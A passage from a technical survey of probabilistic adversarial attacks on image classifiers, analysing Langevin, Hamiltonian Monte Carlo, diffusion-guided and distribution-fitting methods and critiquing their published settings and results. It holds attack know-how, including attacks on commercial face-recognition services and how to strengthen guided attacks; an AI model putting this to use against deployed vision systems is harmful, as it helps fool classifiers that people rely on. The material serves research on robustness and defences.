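Dividing the energy by T is the same as dividing c1 and c2 by T, so a low temperature makes both constants much larger than the ones in the paper. The ridges between valleys grow by the same factor.

In their 2026 training method, Zhang and colleagues used η = 0.3, σ = 0.001, c1 = 0.3 and c2 = 0.42. These settings give a temperature of 0.0000017, so the matching density has c1 = 180,000 and c2 = 252,000. If the temperature were 1, the distance factor would have a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel, and most samples would look like static. With the actual settings, and ignoring the classifier, the noise in the finished image has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, a little over a third of one grey level out of 255. Zhang and colleagues describe this noise as enough to explore the neighbourhood, but rounding the image to 8-bit pixels would remove most of it.

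The procedure is therefore very close to gradient descent from random noise, with a soft distance penalty. Nearly all the randomness comes from the starting point, as it does for PGD with restarts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that starting from noise takes more steps than a conventional attack. They used 100 steps, compared with 10 for their PGD training baseline.

| Setting | Step size | Noise per step | Steps | Effective temperature |
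|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR training | 0.3 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.0000017 |
| Jagatap and colleagues, MNIST | 0.25 | 0.0007 | 40 | 0.000001 |
| Jagatap and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.02 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.36 |

The heavy-noise setting has a temperature near 1, but its chain stops far too early. With γ = 0.05, the distance term removes 0.1% of the displacement per step, so the chain would need thousands of steps to converge.

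Zhang and colleagues also clip every component of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1, which changes the density. In the Gaussian example with c = 5, the density of a clipped chain with small steps is bell-shaped within 1 of the centre but has heavier, exponential tails outside it, which raises the failure rate from 2.3% to 7.6%. With many pixels, clipping some components and not others generally produces a vector field that is not the gradient of any energy, so the stationary density has no simple formula. Clipping acts only where the gradient is large, and c2 = 0.42 keeps the gradient moderate, so the low temperature probably matters more than the clipping.

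### The published MNIST settings

Zhang and colleagues reported using an unsquared L2 distance with c1 = 0.001 and cross-entropy with c2 = 0.01 for their 2023 batch of altered digits with target "1". At temperature 1 the distance factor is nearly flat, so exact samples would be close to static and could not show the traces of both digits that are visible in the pictures.

A short run at temperature 1 doesn't explain the pictures either. Suppose the chain started at the original digit and stopped when the noise was 0.3 per pixel, low enough to leave the digit readable. The step size times the number of steps could then be at most 0.045, and the classifier term would move the image by at most 0.00045 times the length of the loss gradient. A visible change of length 1 would need gradients longer than 2,000. A short run could therefore preserve the original digit but would be unlikely to produce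 traces of a 1.

The settings would make sense at a temperature T of about 0.0000036. With an unsquared L2 distance in n dimensions, a typical sample lies at a distance of n·T/c1 from the original, and this T makes that distance 2.8, which is typical of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. This temperature is equivalent to c1 = 280 and c2 = 2,800 at temperature 1, and it is close to the temperatures of the two low-noise settings in the table.

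Given the resemblance, the most likely cause is too little noise, but rescaling the gradients before each step would have the same effect, and a misprinted constant could also explain the mismatch. The released code doesn't show which explanation is correct. The documentation in andiac's GitHub repository, *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with Probabilistic Perspective*, describes one script that fine-tunes a diffusion model on an original image and another that samples from the result. Both scripts are for the ImageNet experiments, and the documentation doesn't describe a sampler for digits.

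### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo attacks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Tit and colleagues used to estimate rare probabilities, is also the main alternative to Langevin sampling for attacks. The image behaves like a puck that gets a random push and slides over the energy surface, and the sampler then accepts or rejects the end point. Because the puck keeps its momentum, it travels farther than a Langevin chain, which gets a new random push at every step.

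In the Gaussian example with c = 5, a puck that starts at 0 with velocity v is at exactly 5 + v at time π/2. If v is a fresh draw from N(0, 1), this position is an independent, exact sample from N(5, 1). Simulating the path takes about 16 steps of 0.1, while the Langevin chain with ε = 0.1 took about 1,000 steps to get close.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to adversarial examples in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*. They formulated the attack as sampling from a posterior, with the classifier's loss as the energy and a uniform prior over a norm ball. Their method, HMCAM, replaces the usual velocity with running averages of the gradient and its square, like those used in common training optimisers.

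The replacement undermines HMCAM's claim to sample. HMCAM sets the velocity to zero at the start of each path, and in the Gaussian example a puck with zero velocity always ends at 5. The path also starts at the original image, so the only random element is the accept-or-reject draw. The rule as printed always accepts a path that raises the loss. HMCAM is therefore better described as an optimiser with momentum that returns several points along its route.

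The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet32 with a limit of 2/255 per pixel and 100 steps in total. One version used a single long path and did no sampling. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | ResNet32 itself | Transfer to DenseNet121 | Transfer to an adversarially trained ResNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
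| PGD | 98.12 | 56.50 | 4.60 |
| PGD with momentum | 98.93 | 61.01 | 7.44 |
| One path of 100 steps | 98.76 | 64.12 | 9.56 |
| HMCAM, two paths of 50 steps | 98.76 | 65.20 | 10.01 |

Most of the improvement in transfer comes from the momentum rule. The second path adds about one percentage point or less, but it adds more when the examples are made on VGG16, another image classifier. In that case it raised success on VGG16 itself from 86.76% to 93.29%, and transfer to the three other normally trained networks by two to four points.

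In targeted attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, HMCAM succeeded in 17.29% of cases after 10 steps, compared with 5.48% for PGD. After 100 steps, the rates were 35.07% for HMCAM and 31.04% for PGD. The shrinking gap suggests that HMCAM mainly reaches the same kind of result in fewer steps.

Wang and colleagues also attacked three commercial celebrity-recognition services, using a local face-recognition model as the surrogate. They made five images for each of ten pairs of people, and counted a pair as a success only if the service identified all five images as the target. HMCAM succeeded on eight pairs against Clarifai, two against Amazon's service and one against Microsoft's. An earlier competition method succeeded on three pairs against Clarifai and none against the other two. Ten pairs is a small sample, and requiring all five images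 to work is less strict than it sounds, because each image is the starting point for the next.

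## Sampling with a diffusion model guided by the classifier

A diffusion model avoids much of the slow mixing of a Langevin chain on pixels because it starts at high noise and reduces the noise step by step. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues used energy-guided sampling, adding the classifier's gradient to every denoising step of the fine-tuned model that serves as p_dis. Whether the resulting images follow p_adv depends on how strongly the classifier guides each step and on which image it receives as input.

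### One step of Algorithm 2

Let ᾱ_t be the product of the factors 1 − β from the first noising step to step t. A noisy image is then x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, with x_0 the clean image and ε Gaussian noise. Without a classifier, the model draws the next, less noisy image x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ(x_t) and covariance Σ(x_t). Algorithm 2 starts from pure noise x_T and repeats four operations for t = T, T−1, …, 1:

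1. Estimate the noise ε̂ in x_t with the diffusion model.
2. Estimate the clean image: x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.
3. Compute the loss f(x̂_0, y_tar) and its gradient ∇f with respect to x_t.
4. Draw x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ(x_t) − (c/T)·Σ(x_t)·∇f and covariance Σ(x_t).

The second operation is Tweedie's formula, which computes the clean estimate x̂_0 from x_t and the estimated noise. If ᾱ_t is 0.25, a pixel has the value 0.9 and the estimated noise in it is 0.6, the clean estimate is (0.9 − 0.866·0.6)/0.5 = 0.76. For a perfectly trained model, x̂_0 is the average of all clean images that could have produced x_t. Early in the run this average is blurry, but it is still a better input than x_t for a classifier trained on clean images. In *AdvDiff* (2023), Dai, Liang and Xiao gave the noisy image directly to the classifier and found that guidance had little effect in the early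 steps.

The third operation backpropagates the classifier's gradient through the diffusion model, which multiplies it by the covariance of the clean image given x_t, up to a known factor. If all the clean images compatible with x_t have the same ears, the classifier cannot change the ears, even if that would greatly lower the loss. The fine-tuned model therefore supplies a score and also limits the directions in which the attack can change the image.

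Zhang and colleagues also give a variant, Algorithm 4, that keeps more of the original by skipping the noisiest steps. It adds noise to the original up to some step T′ < T and denoises from there. This changes the base distribution even at c = 0, because the samples depend on the original through both the fine-tuning and the starting image. With T′ = 0 the method returns the original unchanged. The command documented in andiac's repository uses 250 steps and starts at step 150. With the usual noise schedule, the starting image keeps about 16% of the original's amplitude, so the fine-tuned model still supplies most of the detail.

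### Where the factor c/T comes from

Sampling from p_vic(x_0)·p_dis(x_0) with a diffusion model is difficult because p_vic depends on the final image x_0, which the model produces only at the last step. Zhang and colleagues split exp(−c·f(x_0)) into T equal factors exp(−(c/T)·f(x_0)) and assigned one to each denoising step. At each step, they replaced the unknown x_0 with the estimate x̂_0.

By their Theorem 2, each step is then approximately Gaussian. The log density of an ordinary denoising step is quadratic in x_{t−1}. If the loss is nearly linear over the small range that one step covers, the extra factor adds a linear term to this log density. Completing the square shifts the mean by −(c/T)·Σ·∇f and leaves the covariance unchanged.

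The theorem takes the gradient at x_{t−1} = μ(x_t), while the algorithm takes it at x_t to save an evaluation. The printed theorem also has an index problem, because it differentiates an estimate that depends only on x_t with respect to x_{t−1}, which strictly gives zero. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) restates the result with the estimate computed from x_{t−1}, which fixes the problem.

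### The exact intermediate energy

An exact sampler would need the density of noisy copies of p_adv. Suppose we draw clean images from p_adv and add noise to them in the usual way. Compared with noisy copies of p_dis, the density at x_t changes by the average of exp(−c·f(x_0)) over all clean images that could have produced x_t. The energy to add at step t is therefore

E_t(x_t) = −log E[ exp(−c·f(x_0)) | x_t ]

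At t = 0 the clean image is known and the energy is c·f(x_0). At t = T, x_T contains almost no information about the clean image, so the energy is nearly constant and the sampler can start from pure noise. Between these steps, the exact shift of the mean is −Σ·∇E_t, with no division by T.

The plug-in estimate is c·f(x̂_0), where x̂_0 = E[x_0 | x_t] is the average of the possible clean images. The exact energy instead averages over those images after the classifier has been applied to each one. If a noisy image could become either of two dogs, x̂_0 is a blend of both, and the classifier's loss on the blend may be unlike its loss on either dog.

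*On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of this kind of approximation. Flow matching trains a network to carry one distribution into another, and in its most common Gaussian form it is equivalent to a diffusion model. The error is small when the added energy varies gently, or when x_t almost determines the clean image, as it does late in the run. A targeted attack often meets neither condition early in the run. The bound contains the squared reciprocal of exp(−c·f(x̂_0)), which is 10^30 at c = 5 with cross-entropy and a target probability of 0.001 for the estimated image.

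### A random walk with T steps

A one-dimensional example separates the error of the plug-in estimate from the effect of dividing by T. A random walk starts at 0 and takes T steps, each with mean 0 and variance 1/T. Its end point follows N(0, 1), the distance distribution of the earlier Gaussian example. As before, the loss is f(x) = −x and success means ending beyond 3. The current position corresponds to x_t and equals the average end point given that position.

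For this loss the plug-in estimate has the correct gradient, because the exact energy at position x with remaining variance r is −c·x − c²·r/2, which has slope −c everywhere. The exact push at each step is c times the step's variance, which is c/T, so the end point moves by c after T steps. Under the (c/T) rule, the push is only c/T² per step, so the end point moves by c/T. The table uses c = 5 and T = 250.

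| Rule | Mean end point | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 0.135% |
| (c/T) rule | 0.02 | 0.144% |
| All T factors applied jointly to the whole walk | 2.51 | 31% |
| Exact tilting | 5 | 97.7% |

The third row shows where the strength is lost. Splitting the classifier term into T factors does not weaken it if every factor contains the true end point. If each factor contains the current position instead, their product depends on the average position along the walk, and the end point moves by only about c/2. Algorithm 2 then loses nearly all of the rest because it draws each step using only that step's factor, ignoring that an early move towards the target also raises every later factor.

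Algorithm 2 as printed is thus plug-in guidance at strength c/T, which is 0.02 for T = 250 and c = 5. A photograph with a target probability of 0.001 is a clear failure. Its cross-entropy is 6.9, and exp(−0.02·6.9) is 0.87, so at strength 0.02 it would be only 13% less probable than an equally natural image that the classifier assigns to the target with certainty. At strength 5 it would be about 10^15 times less probable. An attacker who wants strength 5 from the printed rule needs to multiply c by T, which gives 1,250.

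The margin loss max(3 − x, 0) involves no division by T, so it isolates the plug-in error. At the start of the walk with c = 5, the exact push per unit of variance is 2.90, because many of the possible end points, once weighted by the classifier term, already lie beyond 3. The plug-in estimate evaluates the loss only at position 0, where the attack fails, so it pushes with the full 5. With many small steps, plug-in guidance succeeds in about 85% of runs, compared with 42% for exact samples. An attacker may welcome the higher rate, but the plug-in samples don't follow the stated p_adv.

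### What the released code shows

The repository modifies OpenAI's guided-diffusion code. As Dai and colleagues write it, ordinary classifier guidance shifts the mean by s·Σ·∇log p(y | x_t), where s is the guidance scale, without dividing by T. The documented command sets classifier_scale to 5.0, the same value as the smallest c in the ImageNet experiments.

If the sampling script kept the rule of the code it came from, the strength is 5 and the printed 1/T is an error. If the script follows the printed algorithm, the strength is 0.02. The documentation gives the command without the update rule, so it doesn't show which is correct. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet success rate of 84.5% at c = 5 is easier to explain if the script doesn't divide by T, but this is indirect evidence, because the effect also depends on the size of the classifier's gradients. The command also uses a file called 256x256_classifier.pt,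 whereas the published experiments attacked ResNet-50, so it may differ from those experiments in other ways too.

### Getting closer to the product

One remedy is to train a network to predict the exact guidance. Lu and colleagues proposed a training loss for this in 2023, and Feng and colleagues derived losses for flow matching, one of which includes earlier losses as special cases. The simplest version gives the network a noisy copy of an image x_0 from p_dis and trains it to predict exp(−c·f(x_0)) with the least squared error. The best possible prediction is the conditional average inside E_t. This is difficult to use for attacks because, when the target is rare, exp(−c·f(x_0)) is close to zero for nearly every image from p_dis, so training needs many draws to get a single useful example. The network must also be retrained for each original, target and guidance strength.

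Feng and colleagues' Monte Carlo guidance needs no training. It draws clean images from the base model, weights each by how likely it is to become the current noisy image when noise is added, and uses the weighted average of exp(−c·f) in place of the conditional average. The estimate converges to the exact guidance as the number of draws grows. Feng and colleagues tested their guidance methods on synthetic data, image reconstruction problems and reinforcement learning from recorded data. They consider the Monte Carlo version suitable mainly for gentle energies and fairly low-dimensional data, because its variance is high.

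Targeted attacks are close to the worst case for estimating the average from random draws. In the Gaussian example with the margin loss and c = 5, estimating the average at the first step to within 10% takes about 19,000 draws. With photographs, the estimate also has a problem late in the run, when the noise is small. Almost all the weight falls on the drawn image nearest to x_t, so the guidance depends on a single draw.

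Resampling corrects the output instead of the guidance. Every guided step is a Gaussian with a known mean, so one can compute how probable the same step would have been without guidance. Each finished image gets the weight

exp(−c·f(x_0)) · Π_t ( unguided probability of step t / guided probability of step t )

and the attacker then picks images at random in proportion to their weights. As the number of runs grows, the picked images follow the product of p_vic with the diffusion model's own distribution, whatever guidance produced them. Here p_vic uses the full c.

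However, the correction needs very many runs when the guidance is bad. In the random walk, samples with mean m have a useful share of about exp(−(5 − m)²). The (c/T) rule gives m = 0.02, so one useful sample takes about 6·10^10 runs. With m = 4.5, the share is 78%. Weighting and resampling many images at intermediate steps, as Tit and colleagues did to estimate rare failures, avoids discovering only at the end that nearly all the runs were wasted. It still requires enough images near the target at every stage.

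### Control energy and the direction of the push

The ratio of guided to unguided step probabilities also measures how far guidance has moved the sampler. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, treat guidance as a control u_t added to a diffusion process in continuous time. If the control enters with the same time-dependent factor as the noise, then

KL(guided paths ‖ unguided paths) = ½ · E ∫ ‖u_t‖² dt

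The right side is the control energy, averaged over guided paths. The divergence between the final image distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the path distributions, so if the energy is small, guidance can change the image distribution only slightly. In the random walk, exact tilting with c = 5 requires an energy of 12.5, which equals the divergence between N(5, 1) and N(0, 1), while the (c/T) rule uses an energy of 0.0002.

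Lee and colleagues argue that the harmful part of the classifier's gradient is the part parallel to the score, because it moves images to higher or lower density. Their method, DPAC, removes that part:

u = w − (⟨w, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩)·s

Here w is the classifier's gradient and s is the score. DPAC rescales u to length 1 and adds η times this direction after each denoising step, with η rising over the last 20% of the run.

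The theory's ideal control leaves the density of images unchanged at every noise level. It therefore also leaves unchanged the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target, so it cannot work as an attack. Lee and colleagues describe the projection as only a first-order substitute for this control, and the attack succeeds only because the two differ.

The DPAC paper compares DPAC with its own version of AdvDiff's guidance on 100 ImageNet classes, using ResNet-50 as the victim, the next class in the list as the target, and 1,300 images per setting. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

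| Scale η | AdvDiff guidance: success | AdvDiff guidance: FID | DPAC: success | DPAC: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 50.1% | 35.74 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 97.9% | 34.58 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 100% | 33.90 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 99.9% | 35.09 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 99.6% | 44.89 |

DPAC prevents the collapse at high scales, but an attacker has little reason to use such high scales because both methods succeed almost every time at η = 1. Below η = 1, DPAC is much weaker. The FID differences at η = 1 and 2 are under one point, which is small for 1,300 images.

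Lee and colleagues also report about 66% less energy for DPAC, but they compute this figure from the gradient before rescaling it. After rescaling, DPAC's added perturbation has length η however short the projected gradient was, so the reduction doesn't describe the change to the image. They acknowledge that rescaling breaks the identity between energy and divergence, and they use the figure only as a stand-in.

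### What other guided attacks change

Most other attacks of this kind also add a classifier signal to a denoising process, but they differ in the base distribution, the image at which they evaluate the classifier, and the extra operations around the sampler.

| Method | Base distribution | Classifier signal | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 | model fine-tuned on one photograph | gradient at the clean estimate, strength c/T | none |
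| AdvDiff | a whole class | gradient at the noisy image | corrects the starting noise and reruns |
| ScoreAdv | a class, with parts of a reference photograph | gradient at the noisy image | corrects the starting noise and reruns |
| NatADiff | a text prompt mixed with the target class | gradient at the clean estimate, averaged over crops and flips, length 1 | repeats some steps; retries with more guidance |
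| Black-box method of 2026 | reconstruction of one photograph | estimated from queries, limited size | no fresh noise |

This approach began with AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues. They run a diffusion model that generates a class y, and after each step they add σ_t²·s·∇log p(y_a | x_{t−1}), where y_a is the target, σ_t² the noise variance of the step and s the guidance strength. In this report's terms, p_dis is the model's distribution for the whole class y. After each run, they add the classifier's gradient at the final image to the starting noise and run the model again, five times on ImageNet. They keep an image if the classifier assigns it to the target. Changing the starting noise in this way makes it non-Gaussian, so the output would not follow the product even if every step were exact.

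AdvDiff succeeded on 99.8% of attempts against ResNet-50, and on 98.1% when a defence called DiffPure first cleaned the images with another diffusion model. AdvDiff's images had an FID of 13.1, close to the unguided model's 12.1. An earlier attack based on a generative adversarial network had an FID of 52.8.

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps both AdvDiff rules and adds a reference photograph. At each step it pastes a noisy copy of the photograph into the regions that matter most for the photograph's correct class, found with a saliency map. Pasting pushes these regions towards one image, regardless of the density of the combination. Huang and Tang evaluate a face-recognition model at the clean estimate, arguing that the noisy image misrepresents how such a model behaves, but for classifiers they still take the gradient at the noisy image. ScoreAdv succeeded 97.6% of the time on ResNet-50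 and 51.2% on average on nine other models, compared with 92.1% and 49.7% for AdvDiff in the same test. Its FID was 44.9, against 45.4 for the next best attack in a comparison that left out AdvDiff.

In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) report far larger differences in transfer between the attacks. They found that plain classifier guidance produces almost the same image as no guidance, plus a faint perturbation specific to the victim. With random targets and ResNet-50 as the victim, such images succeeded 98.9% of the time on ResNet-50, but only 0.2% on Inception-v3 and 0.1% on ViT, a transformer network. Huang and Tang report 47.2% and 40.4% for AdvDiff on networks of the same types. Counting any wrong label as a success would explain much of this gap, because Inception-v3 mislabelled 30% of Collins and colleagues' unguided Stable Diffusion images and ViT mislabelled 22%.

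NatADiff generates images meant to fool several classifiers at once. It mixes the prompt for the true class with a prompt that names both the true and target classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger", so that elements of the target appear in the image. It also repeats some of the middle steps, adding noise back and denoising again, which lets the model repair damage from the guidance. If the attack fails, it samples again with stronger guidance.

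With random targets, transfer from ResNet-50 rose to 18.7% on Inception-v3 and 6.6% on ViT, and success on ResNet-50 itself was 96.2%. FID worsened from 27.6 with plain guidance to 42.8. When NatADiff chose a target similar to the true class, transfer was 53.1% on Inception-v3 and 31.0% on ViT, and FID was 30.2. The procedure is far from sampling the product distribution. The retries alone make each image's guidance strength depend on how hard its target was, and Collins and colleagues note that class guidance in general does not follow the noisy densities of any valid diffusion. Including elements of the target class in the scene also raises the labelling problem of the corgi beside the mug, since an image that contains toilet paper may deserve the label "toilet paper".

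Chen and colleagues' November 2026 method starts from Zhang and colleagues' product but doesn't need gradients. The paper uses "score" to mean the classifier's output probability, not the gradient of a log density. The method runs a deterministic denoiser backwards from the original to find a matching noisy image, then denoises it again. After each denoising step, it queries the victim with slightly changed images, estimates which direction lowers the loss, and moves the image in that direction within a fixed limit. It has no fixed target and aims at whichever wrong class is currently most probable.

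With 720 queries per image, the average accuracy of eleven victims fell to 12.1% and FID was 59.6. The strongest transfer-based attack reduced accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. Two additions use the diffusion model's own class information. Steering the denoiser towards the current runner-up class lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the attack, and required one extra query per step. With 60 queries per attack call, searching for a slightly altered prompt lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7.

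Chen and colleagues derive the method from p_adv, but it doesn't sample from p_adv. The denoiser adds no fresh noise, the limit on each move replaces the guidance strength c, and each round of queries stops as soon as the victim misclassifies the image. The only randomness left is in the query directions, so the method searches for one good image while the diffusion model keeps that image natural.

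## Fitting a distribution instead of sampling a given one

Sampling methods aim to draw from p_adv itself. Fitting instead tunes a distribution from an easy-to-sample family to approximate p_adv. After tuning, drawing independent samples takes almost no compute and doesn't require the long chains that Langevin sampling needs. However, the family may contain nothing close to p_adv.

### What the fit trades off

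Let q be any density over images. Averaging log q − log p_adv over samples from q gives

KL(q ‖ p_adv) = E_q[ c1·D + c2·f ] − H(q) + log Z

H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)] is the entropy, which increases as q spreads out. Z is the total of exp(−c1·D − c2·f) and does not depend on q. The best q therefore has a low average distance and loss while being as spread out as possible.

In the Gaussian example, with the loss −x and q = N(m, s²), the part of the objective that depends on q is (m² + s²)/2 − c·m − log s. It is lowest at m = c and s = 1, where q equals p_adv. Without the entropy term −log s, the best width is s = 0, and the fit returns the point attack x = c. With a weight λ on the entropy, the best variance is λ, so λ acts as a temperature.

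The direction of the divergence also affects which q fits best. Suppose p_adv has two equal, well-separated regions. A q that matches one region and puts no samples in the other has a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If q covers both regions but puts 10% of its samples in the gap, where its density is e^20 times that of p_adv, the divergence is about 1.9. A single Gaussian fitted this way therefore tends to cover only one region, and you can't tell from its samples that the other exists.

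### Tuning a Gaussian from queries

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, attacked classifiers that they could only query. For each image they looked for a distribution on the norm ball S around it with a low average loss:

J(μ) = E[ f(x′) ], where x′ = proj_S( ½·(tanh(z) + 1) ) and z ~ N(μ, σ²I)

The tanh function maps z into the pixel range, and proj_S projects the result back into the ball if it lies outside. The loss f is an untargeted margin loss. The attack learns only the mean μ, separately for each image, and σ is fixed at 0.1, a value chosen by grid search.

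An attack can lower J without the classifier's gradient by writing z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The slope of J with respect to μ is then the average of f(x′)·ε, divided by σ, which needs only loss values. In the Gaussian example with the margin loss max(3 − x, 0), μ = 0 and σ = 1, noise draws of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 give losses of 2, 4, 2.5 and 3.5. The average of loss times noise is −0.625, so the attack should raise μ. The true slope is −0.999, so the estimate from four draws has the right sign but the wrong magnitude. Li and colleagues used 300 draws per update and up to 600 updates, for a maximum of 180,000 queries per image.

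J has no entropy term to keep the distribution wide. Instead, the attacker fixes the spread σ by hand. The entropy of a Gaussian doesn't depend on its mean, so with σ fixed, adding an entropy term would not change the best μ, apart from the effects of tanh and clipping. If σ were free, J would not reward a wide distribution, but the margin loss wouldn't force a collapse either, because J is zero for every distribution whose samples all succeed.

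Li and colleagues tested the attack on 13 defended networks and 2 undefended ones. It beat earlier attacks, including some with access to the network's weights, in most cases and matched them in the rest. They attribute part of this success to smoothing. Some defences make the loss so jagged that its slope at one point is useless, but the average over a Gaussian still has a usable slope. The results support the method as an attack more than as a description of a distribution, since the procedure stops drawing from the fitted Gaussian once one sample succeeds. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict a good starting mean from the image, and with a good start the attack often needed fewer than 100 updates.

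### Moving the Gaussian into a flow

Perturbations made of independent noise on each pixel look like noise, so *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) replaces the tanh step with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into images and gives an exact density for each one. It trains the flow once on clean images, then freezes it. For each image under attack, it runs the flow backwards to find the image's code, centres a narrow Gaussian there, and moves the Gaussian's mean using the same kind of query estimate.

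A small change δ_z to the code changes the image by approximately the flow's Jacobian matrix times δ_z, so the pixels change together, along edges and shapes. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that the components of an AdvFlow perturbation are dependent, and contrast this with the independent components of NATTACK. The contrast holds for small CIFAR-10 images, but for NATTACK on ImageNet, Li and colleagues enlarged 32-by-32 noise by interpolation, which makes neighbouring pixels dependent as well.

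Detectors trained to spot adversarial images were generally less accurate against AdvFlow than against NATTACK. One detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of clean data. On CIFAR-10, it separated real from altered images with 95.6% accuracy for NATTACK and 62.2% for AdvFlow. Its accuracy was 97.5% when AdvFlow used an untrained flow, so the drop came from training the flow on clean images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the gap between the two attacks was smaller, and one of the three detectors did slightly better against AdvFlow.

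The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries. The query averages cover only images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded.

| Training of the classifier | NATTACK: success | AdvFlow: success | NATTACK: mean queries | AdvFlow: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 99.4% | 238 | 949 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 39.0% | 41.2% | 875 | 422 |
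| "Fast" adversarial training | 36.9% | 40.2% | 973 | 437 |
| Adversarial training with a rotation task | 38.0% | 40.7% | 942 | 425 |

AdvFlow is more effective against robust classifiers but slower on an ordinary classifier. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) describes an earlier version that moved the mean to the average of the best samples instead of estimating a slope. That version came within about six percentage points of a 100-step PGD attack with full access to the same robust networks.

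With a width of 0.1 around the code of one CIFAR-10 image, and before projection, the fitted distribution has a KL divergence of about 7,100 from the flow's own distribution. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that the fitted distribution closely resembles the density of clean data, but this is true of single samples at best. Like NATTACK, the method has no entropy term, and its width is a fixed setting.

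Both papers report untargeted attacks. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest a targeted version that compares the target's log probability with that of the correct class. That loss reaches zero as soon as the target is more probable than the correct class, even if a third class is more probable than both. A targeted attack must compare the target with the most probable other class.

### Keeping the entropy term

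Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, fit distributions in order to train better classifiers. Instead of the single worst perturbation of each image, they look for the worst distribution p over perturbations δ in the permitted L∞ range, and train the classifier on samples from p. The inner problem is

maximise over p: E_p[ L(x + δ, y) ] + λ·H(p)

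where L is the loss on the correct class y. Without the entropy term, the average loss under p can never exceed the loss at the worst point, so the best p sits on that point and the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

If p may be any density on the permitted range, the answer follows from the identity. Let p* be the density proportional to exp(L/λ) on that range, with normalising constant Z_λ. Then

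E_p[L] + λ·H(p) = λ·log Z_λ − λ·KL(p ‖ p*)

and the maximum is at p = p*. This is a Gibbs density, the exponential of an energy divided by a temperature, and it is an untargeted p_adv with guidance strength 1/λ. Wang and colleagues, who penalise the divergence from a uniform distribution on the ball, get the same density because that divergence and the entropy add up to a constant.

Dong and colleagues don't sample p*. They approximate it in three ways:

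- The explicit form learns a mean and a width for every pixel of every image. The perturbation is δ = ε·tanh(u), with u Gaussian and ε the pixel limit. The gradient passes through the samples to the parameters, so this method needs full access to the classifier. It takes seven steps per image with five samples each, which makes training about five times slower than with PGD.
- The amortised form trains one generator network that reads an image and outputs the means and widths. The cost of learning is shared across all images, and one sample per image is enough.
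- The implicit form gives the generator random numbers as an extra input and lets it output δ directly. This allows any shape of distribution but has no formula for the density, so a second network, which tries to recover the random numbers from δ, supplies a lower bound on the entropy.

On CIFAR-10, an image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood every attack in the test set. Ordinary adversarial training scored 48.26%. The explicit form scored 50.56%, the amortised form 50.04% and the implicit form 49.81%, all with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The explicit form also gained 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on SVHN. The gain was smaller against a stronger baseline that stops training early, from 54.20% to 55.01% under a 100-step PGD attack.

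Sharing one generator across images weakens the attack, apparently because it can't produce a good distribution for every image. Against a normally trained network, PGD reduced accuracy to zero, but the amortised attack left 9.24% of the images correctly classified.

The paper's setting λ = 0.01 is hard to reconcile with its results. Suppose the worst perturbation raises the loss by 1, and all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image contribute equally. The exact p* is then almost flat over the permitted range, and its samples raise the loss by only about 0.01 on average. Yet the fitted distributions attack as well as PGD. They reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for PGD. So the fitted distributions must be much sharper than p*. Stopping after a few steps could explain this, as could averaging the entropy over pixels in the code instead of summing it,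 which would divide λ by 3,072.

Their evidence for variety has a similar gap. Samples from the fitted distributions were 1.95 apart in L2 distance on average, compared with 1.56 for PGD end points. Uniform noise over the same range, which has the highest possible entropy, would average about 1.4. The larger distance therefore comes partly from samples near the edges of the range and doesn't show that the entropy is high. The paper's test of λ is better evidence that the entropy term matters. Increasing λ generally raised both the entropy of the fitted distributions and the robustness of the classifier, though robustness fell when λ became too large.

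### Learning from yes-or-no answers

All the methods so far use the classifier's probabilities or gradients. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration*, need only the predicted label. They train a flow matching model, whose network gives a velocity at each point and time, with the objective

minimise (flow matching error) − λ·P(sample satisfies the constraint)

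For attacks, the constraint is that the classifier's label differs from the true one. The first term replaces closeness and entropy in the identity, since a generator that collapsed to one image would match the training images badly. But this term is a squared error rather than a divergence, so λ isn't a guidance strength and the result doesn't follow a known p_adv.

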